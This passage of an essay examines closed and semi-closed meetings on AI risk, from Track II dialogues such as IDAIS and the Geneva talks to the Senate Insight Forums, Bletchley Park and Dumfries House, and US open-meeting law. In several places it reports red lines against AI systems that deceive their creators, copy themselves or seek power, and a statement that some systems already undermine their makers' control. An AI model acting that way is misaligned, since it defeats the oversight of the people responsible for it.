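Outsiders could not examine the full model, but they knew OpenAI was withholding it and could argue that this was a mistake. If OpenAI had consulted only a few invited researchers and announced nothing, there would have been no such argument. An organisation can keep dangerous details secret and still say publicly that it is doing so and why.

### For and against a closed discussion

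The best argument for discussing a hazard in a closed meeting is that it warns people who can do something about the hazard. Computer security does this through responsible disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker and allows time for a repair before publishing. The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* points out that AI has had less time than computer security or biosecurity to develop such customs. If a flaw affects several developers' models, a meeting can warn all the developers at once.

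A group of experts is also less likely than a single expert to misjudge a danger. The figures below assume that each reviewer has an 80% chance of judging correctly whether a result is safe to publish and a 2% chance of leaking it, that reviewers judge independently, and that the majority decides.

| Reviewers | Chance that the majority is right | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2% |
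| 3 | 90% | 6% |
| 5 | 94% | 10% |
| 11 | 99% | 20% |

Going from one reviewer to three raises the chance of a correct decision by 10 percentage points and the chance of a leak by 4. Going from 5 to 11 adds 10 points of leak risk but less than 5 points of accuracy. The calculation supports a small panel but not a conference. It also overstates the panel's accuracy, because experts from the same circle tend to make the same mistakes.

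Publication would expose those mistakes to people outside the circle, who may know that the supposed danger is impossible or that a cheap defence already exists. In a closed meeting, people can believe a false alarm for years because nobody who could refute it has heard it, and the guests can still leak it. Defenders who were not invited also stay unprotected. The advantage this gives the invited ones is itself a risk. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* mentions that some people at the Oxford workshop considered the concentration of power the biggest threat from AI.

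These objections are strongest for general ideas, which attackers will often think of anyway and defenders everywhere need to know about. They are much weaker for working details of an attack that nobody can yet stop. Someone who finds a flaw in a single company's product can write to the company instead of holding a meeting. A closed session makes more sense when several developers have to act together, or when nobody is sure how dangerous a discovery is. Even then, five guests are usually enough, and the group can publish what it discussed once a fix is in place.

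## Talks between rival states and companies

When a flaw affects several developers' models, a closed session about it has to bring competitors together, and some of them may be Chinese. Governments have long used Track II dialogue for meetings of this kind. It consists of unofficial talks between influential people from rival states, usually professors, retired diplomats and former military officers, who do not speak for their governments. (Track I is official diplomacy.)

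The main attraction of Track II is deniability. Suppose the United States would consider delaying its strongest AI models if China did the same. If an American official said so in a negotiation, Beijing could treat it as a concession and press for more, and opponents at home could attack it. If a professor raises the idea at a private meeting, Washington can say that she spoke for herself. The Chinese guests can still report it to Beijing, and each government can find out whether the other is interested before it has to defend the idea in public.

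Such talks are useful only if some of what people say reaches the governments, so the Chatham House Rule suits them better than a strict off-the-record promise. But the rule protects a participant from her own government no better than from her employer. Deniability also has a drawback, because if Washington can disown a proposal, Beijing can't tell whether Washington ever meant it.

Employees of rival companies can benefit in the same way. A researcher can ask a competitor's researcher how long the competitor might delay a release, and neither company has promised anything.

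### The Pugwash conferences

The usual model for Track II is the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. They began in 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. In 1995 the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize with one of their founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* says they contributed to arms-control treaties and presents a series of meetings on AI as their successor. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, hosted one of those meetings, so it had a stake in the comparison.

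One of the best-documented contributions came in September 1962, when American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed sealed, unmanned seismic stations, nicknamed "black boxes", to detect underground explosions. Their governments could not agree on how to verify a ban on nuclear tests, because the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites and the Soviets thought inspectors would spy. That December, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy and offered three such stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year.

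The black-box idea went from an unofficial meeting to a head of government within about three months, but the treaty did not include it. The United States wanted more inspections, and in 1963 the two sides settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban left out underground tests, which the black boxes were supposed to detect.

Historians and political scientists still disagree about how much Pugwash achieved. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues that contacts between scientists changed Soviet policy, partly because power in Moscow was so concentrated that a scientist with access to top leaders could achieve a great deal. A sceptic can reply that Soviet leaders had their own reasons for restraint, such as the cost of the arms race and fear after the Cuban missile crisis, and that the state decided which scientists could travel. The black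 boxes are consistent with both views. They are good evidence that unofficial talks can supply an idea to governments that already want an agreement, but not that such talks can persuade governments to want one.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) names four convenors: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. FAR.AI organised the first meeting with Russell's research centre and the Ditchley Foundation.

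Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped to develop that meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. The forum started inside FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Heide had already studied how to run such events. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) draws on research about Track II to advise organisers and examines how the meetings could do harm. An obvious danger is that scientists who meet to discuss safety also teach each other how to build more powerful systems.

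The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, which covers the first four meetings, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Meeting | Policymakers the scientists met | Main point of the signed statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | None mentioned | The world needs coordinated research and governance |
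| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Senior Chinese officials and company heads | "Red lines" that AI systems must not cross |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | A group that included a former president of Ireland | AI safety is a "global public good" |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Senior Chinese officials and company executives | Some AI systems already undermine their makers' control |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | None mentioned | States should prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

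The meetings in Beijing and Venice followed much the same pattern. The scientists spent a day in private discussion, turned it into a statement, and presented it to policymakers on the second day. In Venice the private sessions covered early warning thresholds, national AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. IDAIS publishes the topics, the statement and its signatures, but not who argued for what.

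The signatures show who was willing to be associated with the result. Four of the 19 people who signed the Ditchley statement were based in China, compared with 13 of 24 for Beijing, 11 of 31 for Venice and 15 of 32 for Shanghai. The Shanghai count includes Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister for whom IDAIS lists no employer. Six people signed all four statements: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Heide, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI.

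Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is not listed among the signatories of the Shanghai statement, although two of his researchers are. His laboratory helped to host the meeting, and IDAIS names him as a prominent attendee. His absence from the list may not mean that he objected to the statement, since the head of a state-backed laboratory has more to lose than his staff if any part of it displeases officials in Beijing.

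### How the statements changed

The Ditchley statement was general enough for almost any government to accept. It called coordinated action "critical" to keep uncontrolled development of frontier AI from posing unacceptable risks to humanity.

Five months later, the Beijing statement was much more specific. It proposed prohibiting systems that could deceive their creators, help to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* also rules out any system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Another line, quoted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024), would bar any system from acting to "unduly increase its power and influence". This rule is hard to apply because two governments could easily disagree about what is undue.

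The Beijing signatories promised to add to the list at later dialogues. In Venice they instead called for emergency agreements between states, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and research on ways to verify what developers and states claim. Futurism, a technology news site, described the Venice statement as strong on what to do but relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might arise. That criticism is fair, though the same group had described several dangers in Beijing.

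The Shanghai statement again called for red lines, now named "Global Verifiable Red Lines", and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The larger change was that it said some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at control, whereas earlier statements had warned of what such systems might do.

The London statement shifted the focus from AI escaping human control to people misusing it. It predicts that within a year non-state actors with minimal capacity will gain access to some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. It proposes mandatory testing before release and delays where necessary, backed by a "legal compact" rather than voluntary promises alone. It also calls on the leading AI powers, particularly the United States and China, to share warnings about attacks. It no longer uses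 the phrase "red lines" and mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the future risks.

The subject may have changed because AI systems had become much better at finding security flaws. The change was also convenient, because criminals and terrorists threaten both governments, while a statement about state hackers would have set the signatories' own countries against each other. The English text defines non-state actors as non-governmental, so it leaves out the most capable attackers.

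A text for two governments also has to mean the same thing in both languages. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the English original beside the official Chinese translation, and the two differ in places. The call for states to "commit to prevention efforts" becomes, in Chinese, a call for them to commit to working together on prevention. The trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake in the English become hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These look like translation slips, and none changes the recommendations. But a Chinese official who relied on the translation would think less money and more lives were at stake than an American reader would.

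### The Geneva talks

Unlike IDAIS, which announces its meetings, a separate series in Geneva went unreported until the *Financial Times* revealed it in January 2024. Two sessions had taken place by then, in July and October 2023. According to DailyAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere sent people, as did Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions. Google DeepMind was briefed but did not take part. The big Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, did not attend.

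The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation better known for its work on conflicts in the Middle East, convened the talks. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics*, participants said the talks let both sides discuss the technology's risks and encourage investment in safety research. The article also says that governments had been informed. If so, the talks were secret from the public but not from the officials whom the participants might have embarrassed, which is normal for Track II talks.

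The Geneva talks included American developers but not their main Chinese competitors. IDAIS statements drew signatures from the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun, but the only signatories linked to Western developers were Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, and an adviser to xAI. None of the first four statements has a signatory from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Neither series is therefore known to have brought OpenAI together with a Chinese competitor.

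Exposure seems to have changed little. The press named the companies and the dates but apparently not who had said what, so individual speakers kept most of their protection, though the companies could no longer deny having gone. Some of the coverage was hostile. Cohen (2024), in *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*, described the contacts as secret and covert and called Tsinghua "CCP-backed". Exposure did not stop American and Chinese officials from meeting in the same city four months later to discuss the same subject. It is unclear whether the Shaikh Group's own talks continued.

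IDAIS ran less risk of such a story because its hosts disclosed the meeting themselves in a press release. If the Geneva convenor had announced the talks and kept only the discussion private, the participants' remarks could have had much the same protection.

### Talks between companies

Secrecy is more awkward for companies than for diplomats, because competitors who privately agree to hold back their products look like a cartel. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an exemption from competition law and compared the work to airlines cooperating on safety.

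NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, which he thought would protect the companies from new challengers. Two senators have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their technology. The last provision would make it easier for American developers to cooperate against Chinese ones, but it would still be doubtful whether the two groups could agree on anything.

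The comparison with airlines works for sharing accident data but is weaker for an agreement to slow down, which would keep products from customers. Regulators would have good reason to ask what else the companies discussed. Companies that want to coordinate the pace of development would therefore be safer with a published agenda and a lawyer in the room than with the ability to deny what was said.

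In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach. In *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, Maxwell (2026) relays a Politico report that the delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. The conference was presumably The Curve.

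Concordia's head, Brian Tse, and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng said the talks covered Chinese research, safety concerns and a possible international effort to slow development of the most powerful systems. Ng said American researchers particularly wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies took the risks, and whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to.

Concordia AI could tell them a good deal about the companies, but it could offer only an informed guess on the other question, because a non-governmental group cannot commit China to anything. It had already presented its 2023 report on AI safety in China to more than a dozen organisations, including Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Such briefings serve more to correct mistakes about the other side than to negotiate. That has some value if American researchers assume that nobody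 in China worries about the technology, since the assumption is a reason not to slow down.

### Did unofficial talks prepare official ones?

The American and Chinese governments have held two known rounds of official talks on AI risk. On 14 May 2024, delegations met in Geneva. The American delegation came from the White House and the State and Commerce departments, and the Chinese delegation came from five ministries and agencies and a Communist Party office. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) calls the discussion "candid and constructive". The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, thinks the meeting failed to deliver meaningful progress.

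In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the New York talks the countries' first dialogue on AI, despite the 2024 meeting. The two governments announced a continuing dialogue during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, with a session due in November.

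Both rounds of official talks followed unofficial meetings, as the theory of Track II predicts. The May 2024 talks came two months after the Beijing dialogue, and the September 2026 talks came five months after the London dialogue. But unofficial meetings were so frequent that this order is almost no evidence that they led to the talks. Of the 39 months from July 2023 to September 2026, 34 either contained an IDAIS or Geneva session or fell within six months after one. An official meeting on a random date in that period would therefore have had an 87% chance of seeming to result from unofficial ones. IST's *Ahead of Beijing* describes further unofficial contact, in side meetings and private discussions that Western experts held around two conferences in Shanghai and Beijing.

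The Beijing dialogue in March 2024 cannot have caused that year's official talks, because Presidents Biden and Xi had already affirmed the need for them at their summit in November 2023. The Ditchley meeting and both Geneva sessions came before the summit and could have contributed, but so could the British government's conference at Bletchley Park. The summit may also have made the Beijing dialogue easier to hold, since Chinese officials were presumably freer to receive foreign scientists once their president had approved official talks on the same subject.

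The 2026 case is closer to the black boxes because there is a specific proposal to compare with the official one. The London statement called for the leading AI powers to share indicators of cyber threats, and five months later Bessent proposed notification of incidents. The proposals are similar but not the same, and Bessent had other reasons to act. Carnegie mentions that he had already warned about AI attacks on American banks, and that new models were finding security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Nobody has produced an equivalent of Khrushchev's letter, in which an official takes up a proposal traceable to the unofficial meeting.

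The direct claims of influence come from people with a stake in IDAIS. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Zhang, one of its convenors, as saying in Venice that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as "a critical and credible source of references" for policy, but he names no policy. The organisers also report, in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the Beijing statement. Hosts tend to be polite about their guests' proposals, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of influence.

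Similar wording is no better as evidence of influence. At the White House in September 2026, Xi said that AI must always remain "under human control", and the Chinese heading of the Shanghai statement also mentions human control. But Roytburg thought Xi's words echoed speeches given at the UN Security Council the day before, and the phrase was already in wide use by then.

The talks more plausibly influence policy through the people who attend than through the texts they produce. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that senior Chinese AI figures helped make AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though one ranked below economic growth, by appearing at Bletchley and in a public statement on extinction risk. IDAIS could have had the same effect. Two signatories in Shanghai worked for a research academy under China's industry ministry, which had sent officials to the 2024 talks. All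 four IDAIS convenors also sit on the steering committee listed in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), alongside a Singapore government official.

### Who can speak, and who will listen

Track II participants can repeat their government's position and still lobby for action, though a common objection is that they either have no influence or merely repeat the official position. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for security studies, does repeat it, maintaining that China "has repeatedly demonstrated that it is open to international dialogue". An American guest at a workshop could have heard the same from the Chinese embassy. But the paper also urges both governments to discuss AI safety at future high-level meetings.

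Others go further than their government. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects remarks by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the first three IDAIS statements. He has endorsed a call to pause giant AI experiments and said that there is no practical way to keep superintelligence safe. He says this in public, so he hardly needs a closed meeting to be candid, but his foreign colleagues still have to guess how many officials in Beijing agree with him.

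The Chinese government seems to agree only in part. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that Beijing takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed that American developers slow down, the state newspaper *China Daily* called it a "self-serving bid for profit". People who had heard only from the Chinese signatories of IDAIS would probably have expected a warmer response.

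The doubt about influence applies at least as much to the Western participants. IDAIS describes meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but in its accounts of the first four dialogues it mentions no comparable session with serving American officials. If Evangelista is right about Moscow, a few well-connected scientists may have considerable influence in Beijing, where power is also concentrated. In Washington, the signatories would have to persuade a president who wrote on the morning of his summit with Xi that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is."

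## Meetings with governments and the case for openness

Governments also hold closed meetings with the companies they might regulate. A minister or senator can act on what he hears there, so people who were not invited have a stronger complaint than they would about a workshop of researchers. Critics usually make the complaint in a sentence or two, but it has several steps:

1. AI affects everyone, including people who will never receive an invitation.
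2. The meeting shapes decisions about AI.
3. Outsiders cannot see who argued for what.
4. People can hold influence to account only if they can see who exercised it.
5. So nobody can hold the guests to account for their influence on decisions that affect everyone.

This legitimacy objection would stand even if every guest were honest and well informed, because it concerns the public's ability to check.

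### Replies to the objection

Hardly anyone disputes that AI affects everyone, but this supports a weaker case for openness than critics suggest. Interest rates affect everyone too, and nobody proposes that everyone should sit on the Federal Reserve's policy committee. People who have to live with a decision can reasonably demand representation, but then someone has to decide who should represent them. This problem came up at an event held by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private conferences. According to the Ditchley Foundation (2020), the discussion felt like a constitutional convention setting rules for a new world, but it would be hard to decide which delegates to a real one "could gain consensus from the public". Ministers and senators have at least won an election, unlike the executives and scientists who do much of the talking at their meetings.

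How much these meetings shape decisions varies a great deal. Convenors like to tell funders that their meetings influence policy and to tell critics that the same meetings are only conversations. They have much more to justify when they meet privately with people drafting a bill than when they hold a workshop that produces a list of research topics.

The most serious reply is that outsiders do not need to see who argued for what, as long as officials later publish the decision and their reasons for it. The best precedent is the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787. The delegates debated in secret, published the text, and left it to elected conventions in the states to accept or reject it. James Madison, a delegate, said decades later that public debates would not have produced a constitution, because delegates would have felt bound to positions they had taken in public. The political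 theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), adds the condition that citizens must be able to debate openly whether a particular kind of secrecy is justified.

This reply works well for arguments, since a citizen can judge a reason without knowing who thought of it. It works less well when officials publish respectable reasons that are not their real ones. If a company talks a minister out of a testing requirement by promising to build a data centre, the minister can still say that he wants to encourage innovation, and then it matters a great deal who was in the room. The reply also works less well for proposals that were rejected at the meeting, because officials rarely publish reasons for things they did not do. The states could reject the 1787 text as a whole, but they had no vote on clauses that the delegates had quietly dropped.

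### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023 with fellow senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The 22 guests at the first, on 13 September, included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Sam Altman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and the heads of Google and Microsoft. Union leaders, civil-rights advocates and a few researchers also came. More than 60 senators attended. Schumer's office kept out the press and the public. Senators could submit written questions but could not question the guests directly.

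Two senators attacked the format. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, complained that billionaires wanted to lobby Congress "behind closed doors with no questions asked". Josh Hawley, a Republican, called the event a "giant cocktail party for big tech" and asked why the Senate would invite monopolists to advise it and then shut out the public.

Schumer had given his reasons in a speech that June. At an ordinary hearing, each senator asks questions for five minutes, often on unrelated subjects, and he thought Congress would not work out good policy that way before the technology changed again. This criticism is fair, but it supports longer discussions, not necessarily closed ones. The companies were also willing to speak in public. The day before the first forum, Microsoft's president and Nvidia's chief scientist had testified at an open hearing of a subcommittee on which Hawley was the senior Republican.

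The forums were not very secret. Guests told reporters on the way out that Schumer had asked who thought the government should play a role in regulating AI, and that everyone had raised a hand. The question was too broad for the answer to commit anyone to anything. The press also learned that Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, had said his group got one of Meta's models to explain how to make a biological weapon, and that Zuckerberg had replied that people could find such information online. Outsiders therefore heard about the most dramatic moments, which attendees had chosen to pass on.

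Schumer's office later posted written statements by many of the series' more than 150 participants. These are much more useful than the leaks, since each has an author who can be asked to defend it. But they are prepared texts, and the forums were supposed to be valuable for what people said when somebody disagreed with them.

In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap for AI policy. Its best-known recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defence AI research to at least $32 billion a year. The roadmap credits this figure to the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, so it was public more than two years before the forums began. There is still some reason to suspect that executives influenced it, because Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission and was also a guest at the first forum.

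Nobody can trace the senators' omissions in the same way. In May 2023 Altman had told an open Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most powerful models, but the roadmap does not recommend one. Guests may have argued against it, or the senators may have thought it would never pass. The AI Now Institute and other advocacy groups criticised the roadmap in a "shadow report" for offering money to industry and setting few enforceable limits, but they could not say whose arguments had produced the roadmap's contents.

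The forums seem to have had little influence on legislation, since Congress passed no general law on AI before its term ended in January 2025. This weakens the claim that the meetings shaped decisions, unless their main effect was to take up time in which senators might have written a bill.

### Bletchley Park

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, with about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The government published a list of the participating organisations before the summit began. It included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent, as well as critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute.

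More than 100 organisations and individuals, brought together by the Trades Union Congress and two digital-rights groups, had already protested in an open letter. They called the summit a "closed door event" that focused on remote dangers and had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. François and colleagues recall that Mozilla and Columbia University coordinated another letter at the time of the summit, signed by more than 1,800 people. Its signatories called openness "an antidote not a poison", though the letter was mainly about access to AI models, not to meetings.

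The criticism of the guest list was partly right. The government had invited some critics, but it chose which ones, and a union official had good reason to think that a handful of research institutes could not speak for her members. Still, a seat might not have helped her. Governments published the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, while the roundtables were still under way, so diplomats must have settled the wording beforehand. A critic who wanted to change the declaration needed to join the negotiations between governments, which were more private than the summit and attracted much less protest.

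The British government published summaries by the chairs of the first day's roundtables, and a chair's statement on the second day's smaller session, which dealt with government testing of new models. The summaries list points raised without naming the speakers. Readers can see what the groups discussed and get some idea of where they agreed, but they depend on each chair's judgement of what was worth recording.

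Large, open meetings also have drawbacks. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) was written as the AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi, where Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people. It predicted that such a crowded event would not produce a meaningful international agreement, and recommended developing ideas in smaller settings before taking them to large ones. Chatham House gets part of its income from small meetings, but the point is sensible. It only supports keeping meetings small, though, and small meetings can still publish their proceedings.

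### Dumfries House

King Charles's meeting on AI, held on 17 September 2026 at Dumfries House in Scotland, had a public part and a private part. Nine days earlier, before anyone had announced the meeting, *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Politico report that about 30 senior figures would attend. The names of the three known guests came from one anonymous source. A royal official said the King would not offer his own views and wanted to "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate".

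King Charles warned of "existential dangers" if AI fell into the wrong hands, according to The Korea Times' *King Charles warns AI leaders of 'existential dangers'* (2026). Stan's *We will not lose control of our destiny* (2026) notes that in the same speech, which his household published in full, he called AI's development "deeply concerning" as well as intriguing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in his opening remarks that the chance of a serious accident was "definitely non-zero". Huang said in his speech that companies should hold back products that are not safe enough. The Korea Times' *The king and AI* also reports his criticism of calls for the industry to slow down.

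All these remarks were on the record, but the Ditchley Foundation also ran a private discussion of whether a shared set of principles could guide AI. The King did not take part in it, according to The Standard's *King Charles warns tech bosses of 'existential dangers' of AI* (2026). Newspapers published many quotations from Dumfries House, but none of them shows what anybody said in that discussion.

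The guest list also became public piece by piece. Reporters named executives from OpenAI and Anthropic, the British AI minister, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti. The palace confirmed that China was represented but gave no details, according to NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026). Reporter.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος σε ρόλο διαμεσολαβητή*, a Greek article drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the chair of China's expert committee on AI governance was a guest.

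Eleven weeks later, on 4 December, Ditchley published ten "Dumfries House Principles". *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ditchley developed the text in confidential talks with participants. The principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and call for caution at the frontier, fair sharing of benefits and burdens, and human accountability where the stakes are highest. They also demand that power over the technology be accountable, which is slightly at odds with drafting them in private with the companies that hold that power.

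Outsiders cannot tell from the text who argued for what. Benanti has urged governments to slow AI development, and Huang opposes a slowdown. "Caution at the frontier" could be a compromise between them, a phrase that neither cared about, or the remains of a much stronger sentence. It is also unclear how far the companies have committed themselves. *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (Gibson, 2026) quotes George Osborne of OpenAI on the launch. Osborne says that safety should set the pace of progress and that people should always be in control, but the quoted passage does not mention the principles.

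Ditchley would presumably say that the principles decide nothing. They are meant as values and limits against which companies and governments can judge their choices, not as a system of regulation. That is a good answer as long as governments treat them that way. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the country's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a global agreement on AI, as ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports. If diplomats borrow from the principles, a text that nobody voted for will gain some of the influence that Ditchley disclaims.

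Donald Trump was more open about the closed meeting he held on 29 September, twelve days after the King's. He met the heads of several AI companies at the White House and reached an agreement with them. He and the executives then answered reporters' questions for 30 minutes, according to LBC's *Trump signs 'morally-binding' AI agreement with tech leaders amid mounting alarm*. Mint's *Trump gets Big Tech to sign AI safety pledge* reports that he also posted the text, in which the companies promise to work with independent auditors. The public therefore knew within hours what the companies had promised and whom to blame if they broke the promise. It knows less about the Dumfries House Principles. However, it did not learn what the companies had refused, and nobody outside the meeting had a chance to ratify the agreement, which Trump called "almost like a constitution".

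### How secrecy became the story at Harvard

On 10 May 2016 about 150 scientists, lawyers and entrepreneurs met at Harvard Medical School to discuss building very large genomes from chemicals, including a human genome. The organisers, among them the geneticists George Church and Jef Boeke, invited no journalists and asked guests not to contact the media or post on Twitter.

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, turned down his invitation. On the day of the meeting, he and Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist then at Northwestern University, published an essay arguing that scientists should not plan such a project without first discussing openly whether it was right. They asked whether it would be acceptable to sequence and synthesise Einstein's genome, and if so, how many copies to make and who would decide. Endy also wrote on Twitter that people who need secrecy to discuss their research are doing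 something wrong.

Within days, newspapers around the world were reporting a secret meeting about making synthetic human beings. The organisers hoped to cut the cost of building and testing large genomes in cells by more than a thousandfold within ten years, and they said they had no plans to create people. But most readers heard of the secrecy first, and later explanations sounded like excuses.

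Church explained that the organisers had originally planned an open meeting with journalists and a video stream. They had then submitted a paper about the project to a journal, which did not want them to discuss it publicly before publication. The paper came out in *Science* on 2 June, about three weeks after the meeting. This explanation is plausible, since journals do impose such embargoes, but the invitation had told guests that the organisers were leaving out the media so that everyone could speak candidly without fear of misquotation. Both reasons may be true, but organisers who give one reason before a meeting and a different one afterwards look as if they are hiding another.

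Besides the secrecy, Endy and Zoloth objected that the guests were discussing how to do the work before anyone had settled whether to do it, which a video stream would not have fixed. But the organisers could have avoided much of the damage by announcing the meeting, its subject and the embargo in advance, or by waiting three weeks.

### When American law requires an open meeting

The main US law on this subject is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. It covers groups that the president or a federal agency sets up or uses to get advice, if they include anyone who is not a federal employee. An agency must give such a committee a charter, balance its membership among points of view, announce its meetings in advance, open them to the public and keep detailed minutes. It can close a session for specific reasons, such as discussing classified material or trade secrets.

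The Act did not apply to the Insight Forums, because it covers advice to the executive branch, not to Congress. It also does not apply to most privately organised meetings on AI risk. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover a committee of the American Bar Association, even though the Justice Department regularly asked it about candidates for judgeships. A think tank can therefore hold a workshop closed to the public and send its recommendations to the White House.

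Officials can also avoid the Act when they organise a meeting themselves, because the rules exempt meetings at which an official asks each guest for an individual opinion and does not seek advice from the group as a whole. The Act probably applies if an agency invites 30 AI experts and asks them to agree on rules for testing models, but probably not if it asks them for their separate opinions. An agency that wants privacy therefore has a reason to avoid a consensus statement, which would have been the easiest thing for the public to inspect.

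The Act has opened at least one important series of AI meetings to the public. The national security commission that Schmidt chaired met in private until the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued it. In June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission was an advisory committee under the Act, and it began holding public meetings. Its members included Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the closed AAAI panel in 2009. The commission finished its report in March 2021, so openness evidently did not stop it from working, though nobody seems to have measured whether its members became more guarded.

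Trump's meeting in September 2026 probably fell outside the Act, because the executives were making promises for their own companies, not giving collective advice. LBC reports that he was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. The Act would normally apply if the board's members came from outside government and advised him as a group, but not if they were all federal employees or mainly enforced rules.

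### What convenors can disclose

Most convenors of closed meetings on AI can thus decide how much to publish. The table compares the main options. The drawbacks it lists are judgements, because the best evidence on candour, from the Federal Reserve, concerns full transcripts rather than milder measures.

| What the convenor publishes | What outsiders gain | Cost in candour |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | They can check whether a sponsor had a stake in the result | Almost none |
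| Agenda | They can see which subjects the convenor left out | Low, especially after the meeting |
| Guest list | They can see which groups were missing, and know whom to question | Low to moderate, because remarks become easier to trace |
| Summary with reasons and rejected options | They can judge the arguments and see what the meeting dropped | Moderate, because guests speak with the summary in mind |
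| Dissents, without names | They can tell how real the agreement is | Low for a count, higher for detailed objections |
| Transcript with names | They can see who argued for what | High |

Naming the funders is the easiest remedy, since it reveals nothing about what any guest said. François and colleagues do it in one line, thanking Mozilla and Columbia University for funding and hosting their meeting on AI openness. A convenor who names funders may lose donors who insist on anonymity, but those are the donors outsiders would most like to know about.

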